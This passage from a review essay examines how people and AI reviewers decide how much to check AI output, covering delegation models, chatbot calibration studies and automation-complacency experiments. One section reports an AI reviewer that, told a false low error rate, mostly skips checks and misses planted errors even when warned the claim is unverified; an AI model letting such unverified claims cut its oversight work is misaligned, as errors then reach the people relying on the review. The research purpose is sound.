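Workers can also be wrong about where an error is likely to be, but Lijo's model doesn't include beliefs about location. Hong shows that a search plan can be optimal given the searcher's beliefs and still find the target less often than another plan. This disadvantage fades if the search continues long enough, because the chance of detection approaches 100%, but a worker who checks a draft for four minutes stops too early to benefit.

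### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. This let him control what the reviewer was told and count every check it made, but the results are not evidence about people.

Each draft was a brief containing nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter that ended in June 2026. The companies filed these accounts too recently for them to be in the model's training data. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. The reviewer was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and that missing an error would lose 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth making if more than 4.5% of drafts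 (27/600) contained an error.

Lijo stated the true error rate in 120 reviews. At a rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no checks. At 5%, 54% covered every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. Average effort rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but 96% of the reviews included either no lookups or all nine. Checking all or nothing wasn't quite the best policy. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so at a 5% error rate a single lookup would have beaten a full check by about four minutes.

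Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. When he stated the true rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When he stated a rate of 3%, so that m was 10, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures. Using the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

The size of this effect depends partly on Lijo's choice of a 3% stated error rate, which is just below the break-even point of 4.5%. Reviewers told 10% checked every line in every review, so a reviewer told 10% when the true rate was 30% would probably have caught every error too, and understating the error rate by a factor of three would have done no harm.

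The reviewer missed errors because it checked less, not because it became more likely to accept what it saw. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Lijo repeated the 3% condition with an added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and 7 of the 12 wrong figures went uncorrected.

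The reviewer could also check too much. When it was told nothing about the drafter's error rate, it checked every line of 20 drafts from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and found nothing to correct. That model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was very probably below 2.1%. At the stated prices, the reviews weren't worth their cost.

Lijo fixed his hypotheses and analysis before the main run, and the effect of the false error rate is too large to be due to chance. But he tested only one reviewer model, and the experiment couldn't show whether the share of missed errors stays constant as the drafter improves, because nine lookups always found the error. The reviewer's instructions also listed every cost. In all 20 reviews at a 2% error rate where it made at most one lookup, it wrote out a comparison of the costs before deciding. People seldom have such a list of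 costs, so they may respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

### A worker who can also do the task herself

In Lijo's model, the worker always starts from an AI draft. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker can do the task by hand instead. If she gives it to the AI, she chooses how hard to check the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each unit of effort lowers her payoff by 1. Whenever she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

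In their main example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so a success is worth 14 more to her than a failure. For a fast worker, doing a task by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. Giving it to the AI without checking saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is a loss of 1.4. She would rather do the task herself, unless she can make up the difference by catching the AI's errors.

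Whether the worker delegates to the AI depends on her skill. If she would catch less than 41% of its errors at full effort, she does every task by hand. If she would catch slightly more than 41%, she gives every task to the AI and checks with an effort of 0.75. The switch is abrupt because her expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating all or none.

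A slower worker, whose cost of doing a task by hand is above 1.4, prefers the AI even without checking. The switch between manual work and unchecked delegation at that cost is also abrupt. But the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual, because the best checking effort starts at zero and grows with the worker's skill. The abrupt switches also become more gradual if handing over each additional task is harder than the last. Huang and colleagues add a cost of that kind and find a range of workers who delegate only some of their tasks.

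So a lot depends on how many of the AI's errors a worker catches, and the paper offers little evidence on that. Huang and colleagues show how to measure it using the records of one clinician, who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's output. The clinician alone agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15. They infer from this that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate rests on a difference of one case, and they present it as an illustration, not a test of the model.

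### When the worker misjudges the AI

In an extension, the worker believes that the AI succeeds at 70% or 60% of tasks when it actually succeeds at 65%. If she believes 70%, she hands the AI, without checking its work, any task that would take her more than 0.7 units of effort by hand. That threshold is 1.4 for a calibrated worker and 2.1 for one who believes 60%.

Suppose the fast worker is a poor checker who would catch only 29% of the AI's errors at full effort. If she is calibrated, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If she believes the AI succeeds at 70% of tasks, she gives it every task and checks with an effort of 0.17. She catches 6% of its errors, and her success rate falls to 67%.

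With m at only about 1.17, the same mistake would lose the worker four seconds per draft in Lijo's example. Here it lowers the success rate by eight points because it changes who does the work. The worker who makes this mistake also checks more than the calibrated worker, who has no AI output to check.

Underrating the AI hurts a different kind of worker, one who is good at checking. Suppose the fast worker would catch 55% of the AI's errors at full effort. If she estimates the AI's accuracy correctly, she delegates, checks carefully and succeeds 78% of the time. If she believes the AI succeeds at only 60% of tasks, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. Across the range of skills, Huang and colleagues find that overrating the AI increases the number of cases in which an institution is worse off for having it. Underrating the AI reduces both the number of workers it harms and the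 number who benefit.

A real improvement in the AI can do harm in the same way. If its success rate actually rises to 70%, the poor checker delegates everything, as she did when she only believed it had risen, and her own success rate falls from 75% to 71%. She accepts this because the AI saves her effort, but her employer, who has more at stake in each task, would prefer her to keep working by hand.

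### Checking too little with accurate beliefs

Workers' conflict with the institution also affects how hard they check. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the institution and 14 to the worker, and the institution counts only 30% of her effort against its own payoff. A calibrated worker will therefore usually stop checking earlier than the institution would like.

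The model's numbers allow a rough comparison between this problem and a mistaken belief. Suppose the cost of doing a task by hand is 2.5 and a worker checking at full effort would catch half of the AI's errors. The institution wants her to check with an effort of 1. She chooses 0.67 if she judges the AI's success rate correctly, and 0.55 if she believes that it succeeds at 70% of tasks. Correcting her belief would leave nearly three-quarters of the shortfall.

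Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers for the effort they spend checking. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker who overrates the AI would choose an effort of 0.73, more than the calibrated worker chooses without the payment. The institution would need to observe how hard she checks, which it can't do if it sees only the finished work.

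## Chatbot users: believed accuracy, actual accuracy and why the gap can last

The liability and drafting models describe what happens if users overrate an algorithm, but experiments are needed to find out whether real users do so, and by how much. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this for chatbots in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, when Steyvers described the result to UC Irvine (2025) as a disconnect between what language models know and "what people think they know".

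### Three numbers for every answer

Steyvers and colleagues compared a language model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them and with whether the answers were right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it picked. For a short trivia answer, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Users never saw these probabilities. They read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

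In the first experiment, 122 participants each judged 40 answers for a flat fee. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points. To calculate it, the researchers grouped the estimates by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averaged the differences.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Error of the model's confidence | Error of users' confidence | Users' error with matched wording |
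|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

(The paper calls the last model GPT-4o, but the researchers ran the smaller "mini" version.)

The calibration error includes both underconfidence and overconfidence. The paper also gives a measure of overconfidence alone, and together the two imply that users overrated GPT-3.5 by 18 to 26 points on average, PaLM 2 by 17 to 29, and GPT-4o mini by 0 to 17. For GPT-3.5, users put the error rate at 19% to 27% when it was 45%, so the understatement factor m was between 1.6 and 2.4. A mistake this large would still seldom stop anyone from checking. In the wrist clinic, a check was worthwhile at any error rate above 7.5%, and these users' estimates were well above that.

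The questions were also harder than usual, because the researchers picked many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions. Someone who thought the model was right 80% of the time would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment but underestimated it on the larger sample.

Users had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, which may matter more for checking than the average gap between believed and actual accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, users rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. A user who checks only the answers they doubt will therefore often check right answers and miss wrong ones.

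### Longer explanations and words of doubt

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Users were more confident in answers with longer explanations, meaning they believed errors were less likely, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

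The wording also strongly affected users' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that chooses the phrase to fit its own confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. The last column of the table shows the improvement, which is probably slightly overstated because nobody used such a chatbot and the researchers chose the cut-offs between phrases that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 averaged 20.3 points, which is still lower than 26.4.

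More accurate beliefs about the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to correct the model, so their chance of catching an error (the d of the checking rule) was close to zero, and knowing which answers were doubtful did little to help them.

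### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with models released in 2026. But recent work suggests that its premise still holds, namely that models have information about their own reliability that their answers don't convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a simple linear formula, applied to a model's internal activity, predicts how often the model will get a question right. The model's stated confidence is nearly unrelated to that signal.

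*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, with more overconfidence on harder questions. A user who believed the stated confidence would expect an error rate of 12% when the actual rate was 21%, so m would be 1.75. The paper suggests that training may contribute to this overconfidence if the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones. Steyvers and colleagues raise a similar possibility about long explanations.

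Confidence in a chatbot is easy to confuse with confidence in one's own work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people who answered biology questions with a model's help were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. People without a model were right only about 35% of the time when equally sure, so much of this overconfidence doesn't come from overrating AI.

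### People who underrate an algorithm

Overestimation is common but not universal. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people sentences from shoppers and a program's guess about whether each shopper wanted a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood, and others were impossible, such as one asking only for something new and cheap. In three versions of the experiment, the program was right 73% of the time, and only the sentences it got wrong differed. Participants judged it least accurate when its mistakes were on easy sentences and most accurate when they were on impossible ones. In two further versions, the program made no mistakes, but participants rated it less accurate when it sorted a mixture of easy, difficult and impossible sentences than when it sorted only easy ones. With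 the mixture, they must therefore have underestimated its accuracy on average.

Two equally accurate programs can therefore leave their users with different beliefs about how much checking is worthwhile. Errors that users can't recognise at a glance do little to lower believed accuracy (p̂), even though these are the errors a proper check is meant to catch.

People may underrate an algorithm even after learning how accurate it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from 160 photographs whether someone was over 21, with advice from an AI that was right 76% of the time. Half of the participants were told this figure at the start. At the end, those who had been told it estimated on average that the AI had been right 68% of the time, and the others estimated 67%. The advice raised participants' accuracy from 62% to 66%, so most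 would have done better by always following it.

Individual estimates varied a lot around these averages. Participants who hadn't heard the figure underestimated the AI's accuracy by about 9 points on average, but a typical estimate was 18 points away from the truth, so some of them must have overestimated it. A sizeable minority could therefore check too little even if people underestimate the AI on average.

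### Judging AI by what people find hard

Papenmeier's result fits a more general idea. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too. They would then take a failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence, and a success on a hard one as a sign of brilliance.

Dreyfuss and Raux measured the difficulty of 414 problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard a problem was for people. The researchers then had 911 people predict whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and another 222 make the same prediction about a randomly chosen person.

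Participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of solving a problem by 0.65 percentage points for each additional percentage point of people who failed it, and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by 0.32 points. They therefore expected ChatGPT to do 16 points worse on a problem that 60% of people fail than on one that 10% fail, although it did equally well on easy and hard problems. If their average belief was about right, they overrated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underrated it on the hard ones. A user with these beliefs would check the hard problems and let errors through on the easy ones.

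Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem and could revise their estimate. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised it more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

Experience didn't always correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both. When it appeared as a nameless "black box", 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact shares are uncertain. The direction of the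 difference matches Dreyfuss and Raux's prediction that people who see the AI do better on hard problems will conclude that it is also better on easy ones.

A later test did not find the same asymmetry. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid an average of $0.23 to use the tool after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People may have weaker views about which diagrams should be easy than about which school mathematics problems should be.

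### Do users expect diminishing returns?

In the 2022 liability model, a user overrates the algorithm but still understands that each further unit of quality adds less accuracy. No study seems to have tested this directly. A test would require asking people how accurate they expect successive versions of a model to be, when its true accuracy is known, or what they would pay for each upgrade.

Anthis and colleagues come closest, because their participants bid real money after seeing different error rates. Participants first watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then named the most they would pay to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. The best strategy under this procedure is to bid exactly what the chance of the reward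 is worth, which for someone who doesn't mind risk is $0.50 times the believed chance of success.

| Accuracy seen | Bid if that accuracy continued | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |
| 70% | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 90% | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |

When the accuracy people saw rose by 40 points, the belief implied by their bids rose by only 12, a slope of 0.3. In the 2022 model, the user's belief also rises more slowly than actual accuracy, but that user overestimates accuracy, whereas these bids imply that people underestimated it.

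The bids are an imperfect measure of belief. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own skill, and ten examples are little evidence. People who dislike risk also bid less, whatever they believe. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants who could see that some AI systems were right 90% of the time still delegated only about 58% of their predictions to those systems.

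Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% increased bids by about as much as raising it from 70% to 90%. This fits the shape of Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 formula, in which believed accuracy rises in a straight line with true accuracy. But the experiment varied accuracy itself and not the investment behind it, so it doesn't show whether users expect diminishing returns to that investment.

Better models may be harder to judge. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which people were less accurate at predicting what larger models could do. This finding covers prediction errors in general, so it doesn't show whether people expected too much or too little from the increase in size.

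### Why a wrong belief can last

Users may not learn how accurate a chatbot is just by using it. A user often finds out whether an answer was right only if she checks it, and whether she checks depends on how accurate she already believes the chatbot is.

Suppose checking an answer is worth the effort only when the error rate is above 5%, and the chatbot's true error rate is 10%. A user who starts out believing the rate is 3% never checks. If errors stay hidden until someone looks for them, she gets no evidence of the true rate. After 1,000 answers, about 100 of them wrong, she still believes the rate is 3%.

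A wary user initially believes that 15% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, so she checks them. If that belief counts as much as 20 earlier answers, three of them wrong, and her first 100 checks find ten errors, her estimate becomes 13/120, or 10.8%. This is close to the true error rate, and she correctly keeps checking.

If the chatbot erred only 2% of the time, the wary user would check about 67 answers on average before her estimate fell to 5% and she stopped. Her estimate would then stay at about 5%, well above the true rate. This error does her no further harm, because a calibrated user wouldn't check either. Selective checking therefore tends to leave users with either harmless overestimates of the error rate or harmful underestimates. Even a wary user can end up with a harmful underestimate. If the true rate is 10%, there is about a 3% chance that a lucky run of right answers lowers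 her estimate to 5%, where it stays because she has stopped checking.

The trusting user would need little evidence to change her mind. If her belief also carries the weight of 20 answers, one error among her first 11 checks would raise her estimate of the error rate above 5%, and she has a 69% chance of finding at least one. She skips those checks because she values each one only for the error it might catch. If she also counted what a check would teach her about later answers, a few early checks could be well worth the effort. The trap depends on her considering only the current answer, or on a much firmer prior belief.

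In practice, users discover some errors without checking, but this can make things worse. Suppose that a trusting user discovers one error in five this way and counts every other answer as right. She would then estimate an error rate of 2%, and grow surer of it the more she used the chatbot. With these numbers, she would start checking only if she discovered more than half of all errors without a check. The lawyer who ignored a warning from Lexis and said its AI tool had never caused a problem may have reasoned like this.

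### When colleagues don't check either

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds a similar asymmetry into a simulation of 400 people. At each of 100 steps, everyone faces a task and can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify the answer. Only verifying reveals how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that is biased upward, so people can judge an answer to be better than it was.

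People in the simulation can also learn from their neighbours in a network. This learning alone made their beliefs more alike but did not make the average person more careless. Biswas measures overreliance by counting the answers people accept unchecked, weighted by how wrong the answers are. The score stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 across different kinds of network. It rose to about 0.51 when people also found unchecked use more attractive as they saw more of their neighbours doing it.

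In Biswas's equations, seeing colleagues accept answers directly increases the appeal of doing the same, and this effect doesn't depend on p̂, the user's belief about accuracy. But it also leads users to check less, which gives them less of the only undistorted evidence about the AI. Conformity can therefore prolong a mistaken belief that it didn't create.

A simplified version of the model shows how a group might tip. Let u be the share of people who use the AI unchecked. It settles where

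u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

In this model, s is the influence of other people's example, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ (theta) measures how reliably people choose the option that looks better to them. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the share of people who use the AI unchecked settles at either about 7% or about 93%, depending on where the group starts. In the full simulation, where people differ in skill and belief, Biswas found a gradual shift rather than this sharp divide. Making other people's checks visible reversed the collapse in checking in that simulation, and so did weakening the influence of unchecked use. Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms, not as a forecast, and no experiment has yet measured how strong this influence is among real colleagues.

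### When the truth appears only after acting

A user can't always check a machine's prediction. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy, so if she accepts its advice not to order one, she doesn't learn about any tumour it missed.

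De Véricourt and Gurkan identify two ways in which the doctor can then fail to learn how accurate the machine is. She may never make up her mind, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Or she may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better than she is. In the model, high stakes contribute to this mistake because they lead her to do what seems best for each patient instead of what would teach her most about the machine.

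### What visible failures do

Users' beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy can improve quickly when its failures are obvious. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence.

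Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. In the last conversation, the adviser argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of these students if it had always been right before, but only 21% if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Among students who weren't shown the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

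Reliance on GPT-4.5 was high from the start, and only evidence of errors lowered it. If users generally start this way, many will be like the trusting user, who has no reason to make the checks that would correct her overestimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

Feedback didn't remove all the excess reliance. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that students had just seen fail four times still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they felt unsure about. Users would also find it much harder to notice that an ordinary chatbot is unreliable, because one that errs 10% of the time will give four right answers in a row 66% of the time.

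Without feedback, a slightly lower opinion of an adviser may not be enough to change people's behaviour. Students whose adviser had always been wrong rated it as wrong more often than students whose adviser had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the two advisers were about equally persuasive on the last question, at 89% and 90%.

Seeing a chatbot fail can also make people underestimate its accuracy. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually accurate. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings of the question and others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to Dewey and 3.3% went on to use it, compared with 39% and 1.3% of those who saw the bizarre ones.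 Parents who don't use Dewey won't see the good answers that might have changed their minds.

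## Plant operators and maze solvers: experiments that measured checking

Counting how often people check predictions doesn't show whether they check too little. The doctor in the wrist clinic never looked at a film, and that was the right choice when the algorithm erred on only 5% of them. An experiment on checking therefore needs a benchmark for how much a well-informed person would have checked. Psychologists who study how people supervise automatic systems were arguing about this long before chatbots existed.

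### How many missed faults are too many?

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an influential experiment on complacency, the tendency to watch an automatic system too little. Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. They overlooked many more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but caught failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and colleagues took the missed failures as a sign of complacency.

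Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed faults alone don't show complacency. Someone with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, and even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults. She is complacent only if she looks less often than that schedule requires. The 1993 experiment counted the failures people caught, and we can't tell from that count how often they looked or should have looked. The good results with a single task fit the objection, because they show that people could see the failures when no other work competed for their attention.

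An invented example shows how much an ideal operator might miss. Suppose a gauge shows each fault for 10 seconds, and there is one fault every 10 minutes on average. Missing a fault does 200 times as much harm as a single glance does by interrupting the operator's other tasks. If she glances at random moments, she does best with about one glance every 8 seconds, and she then misses 30% of the faults. If faults are half as common, the best rate falls to about one glance every 20 seconds, and she misses 60%. Her beliefs are correct in both cases, but a researcher who saw only the misses would probably call her complacent, especially with the more reliable machine.

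### A benchmark for a simulated plant

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking directly and compared it with a benchmark. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes their method and extends it.

Participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature steady until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A diagnostic aid then names the fault. Participants can send a repair order straight away, or first compare the diagnosis with tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each of these stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after 10 seconds, so the computer can log every reading they open.

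For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings were needed to tell whether the diagnosis was right. The simplest faults required two readings, and more complicated ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions in the system, because two different faults would otherwise look the same. An operator's score was the share of the necessary steps she took before sending the repair order.

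In the 2008 experiment, 21% of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, they had generally not checked enough to see that it was wrong, and few of those who checked everything necessary followed it. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't, but training didn't solve the problem completely.

Experiencing one kind of failure can leave people no more careful about another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that occasionally failed to raise an alarm, and only told the others that failures might occur. Participants who had experienced the missed alarms became more watchful for faults that the aid hadn't announced. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were no less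 likely to follow a wrong one. They may have judged the aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, which would be reasonable, since a system that misses some faults can still correctly diagnose the ones it detects.

The benchmark in these experiments is a complete check, which isn't always worth making. Suppose 5% of diagnoses are wrong, and each reading has an independent 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. After three readings that fit the diagnosis, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.65%, and a fourth reading is only about an eighth as likely as the first to expose an error. An operator who stops there scores 75% and may be doing the right thing. But in the 2012 experiments, the researchers explicitly told participants to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A score below 100% therefore shows that participants checked less than they were asked to, though they may still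 have checked as much as was worthwhile.

### Looking without noticing

In the first of the 2012 experiments, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. Each student received €70 regardless of performance. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right and the 19th was wrong.

While the aid was right, students took 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, and this share didn't fall noticeably over time. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. Counting every click would have shown a steady decline in checking, even though the students were mostly learning which readings they could skip.

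Students checked somewhat less thoroughly when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The drop was largest among students whose aid also carried out the repairs, and they tended to skip interventions rather than readings. The aid was equally accurate on all of these faults, so this looks like an effect of c, the effort of checking, although students could have believed that the aid was better at some faults than others.

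The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 followed the diagnosis even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when information conflicts, while those who accepted it went through the readings at their normal pace.

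Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, and tested this in a second experiment with 88 students using the most automated version of the aid. Right after each student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the necessary readings.

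In the checking rule, these students made the check but had a low d, the chance that a check finds an error. Overrating the aid's accuracy may still have contributed to this. An operator who is almost sure that a diagnosis is right may open the readings because someone told her to, and pay them little attention. A high p̂ would then make her check less carefully but just as often, and a log of clicks wouldn't show it. The experiments don't test this, because they don't relate what each student believed about the aid to how carefully she read.

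In the first experiment, the aid still helped overall. Without it, students got about 9% of the ordinary faults (1.6 of 18) wrong at the first attempt. With it, they got almost none of those wrong, and the aid's single wrong diagnosis added an average of 0.4 errors. A student who cared only about the number of correct repairs would have been right to want the aid, even knowing it would sometimes mislead her.

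### What one failure changed

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid. Half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The final wrong diagnosis came after either 5 or 20 correct ones. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
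| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one failure cut the share of students who were misled from 20% to 5%. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. Among students who had not seen a failure, fewer were misled after the longer run, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a good record made people careless. With so few students in each group, this may well be chance.

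Manzey and colleagues measured trust and checking in the same people, which few experiments do. In the two groups with the longer session, students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the early failure took 97.4% of the necessary checking steps across the session, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap persisted while their trust recovered. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but checking didn't fall significantly.

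This result is consistent with beliefs driving checking. If a check is worth making at any error rate above 2%, a student whose estimate drifts from 15% down to 5% should still check everything. Students could also have learned something from the early failure besides the aid's error rate. They saw what a wrong diagnosis looks like, and they may have become convinced that the instruction to check was serious.

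Students also had to estimate the aid's reliability in the questionnaire. That estimate is much closer to p̂ than a trust rating is, but the published results cover only the trust ratings, so they don't show how perceived accuracy related to checking.

### The maze experiments

The plant experiments gave people little reason to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because their pay was fixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues examined that trade-off in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which suggested an answer that was sometimes wrong and, in some conditions, explained it. They could accept the suggestion, solve the maze themselves, or use the explanation, if there was one, to check the suggestion.

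Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this is because those explanations saved hardly any work. If the AI answers a question about a passage of text, for instance, reading its explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

Suppose a participant thinks 20% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, and a wrong answer loses her 50 cents. A check that always finds the error is then worth 10 cents to her. The table gives invented values for the effort of each way of checking, also in cents.

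| Maze | Effort to solve it alone | Effort to use the explanation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 6 | checks | checks |
| Hard, clear explanation | 30 | 6 | accepts | checks |
| Hard, difficult explanation | 30 | 30 | accepts | accepts |

An explanation changes her behaviour only in the middle row, where a check is worth more than the effort of using the explanation but less than the effort of solving the maze.

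When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to use, and easier explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more. In a fourth study, with 114 people, a higher payment for correct answers made participants accept fewer wrong suggestions. The last study, with 76 people, measured how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued explanations more in harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to understand.

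This is good evidence that people respond to c and L. It is much weaker evidence about p̂, because a participant who accepts a wrong suggestion may think either that errors are rare or that they have minor consequences.

Comparing payments helps with this. If the higher payment is assigned at random, the two groups should start out with similar beliefs about the AI, so a difference between them is probably due to the money. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining acceptance of wrong answers comes from overestimating the AI's accuracy. Explanations are harder to interpret than payments because they can both make checking easier and make the AI seem more competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust may matter too, but they didn't study it.

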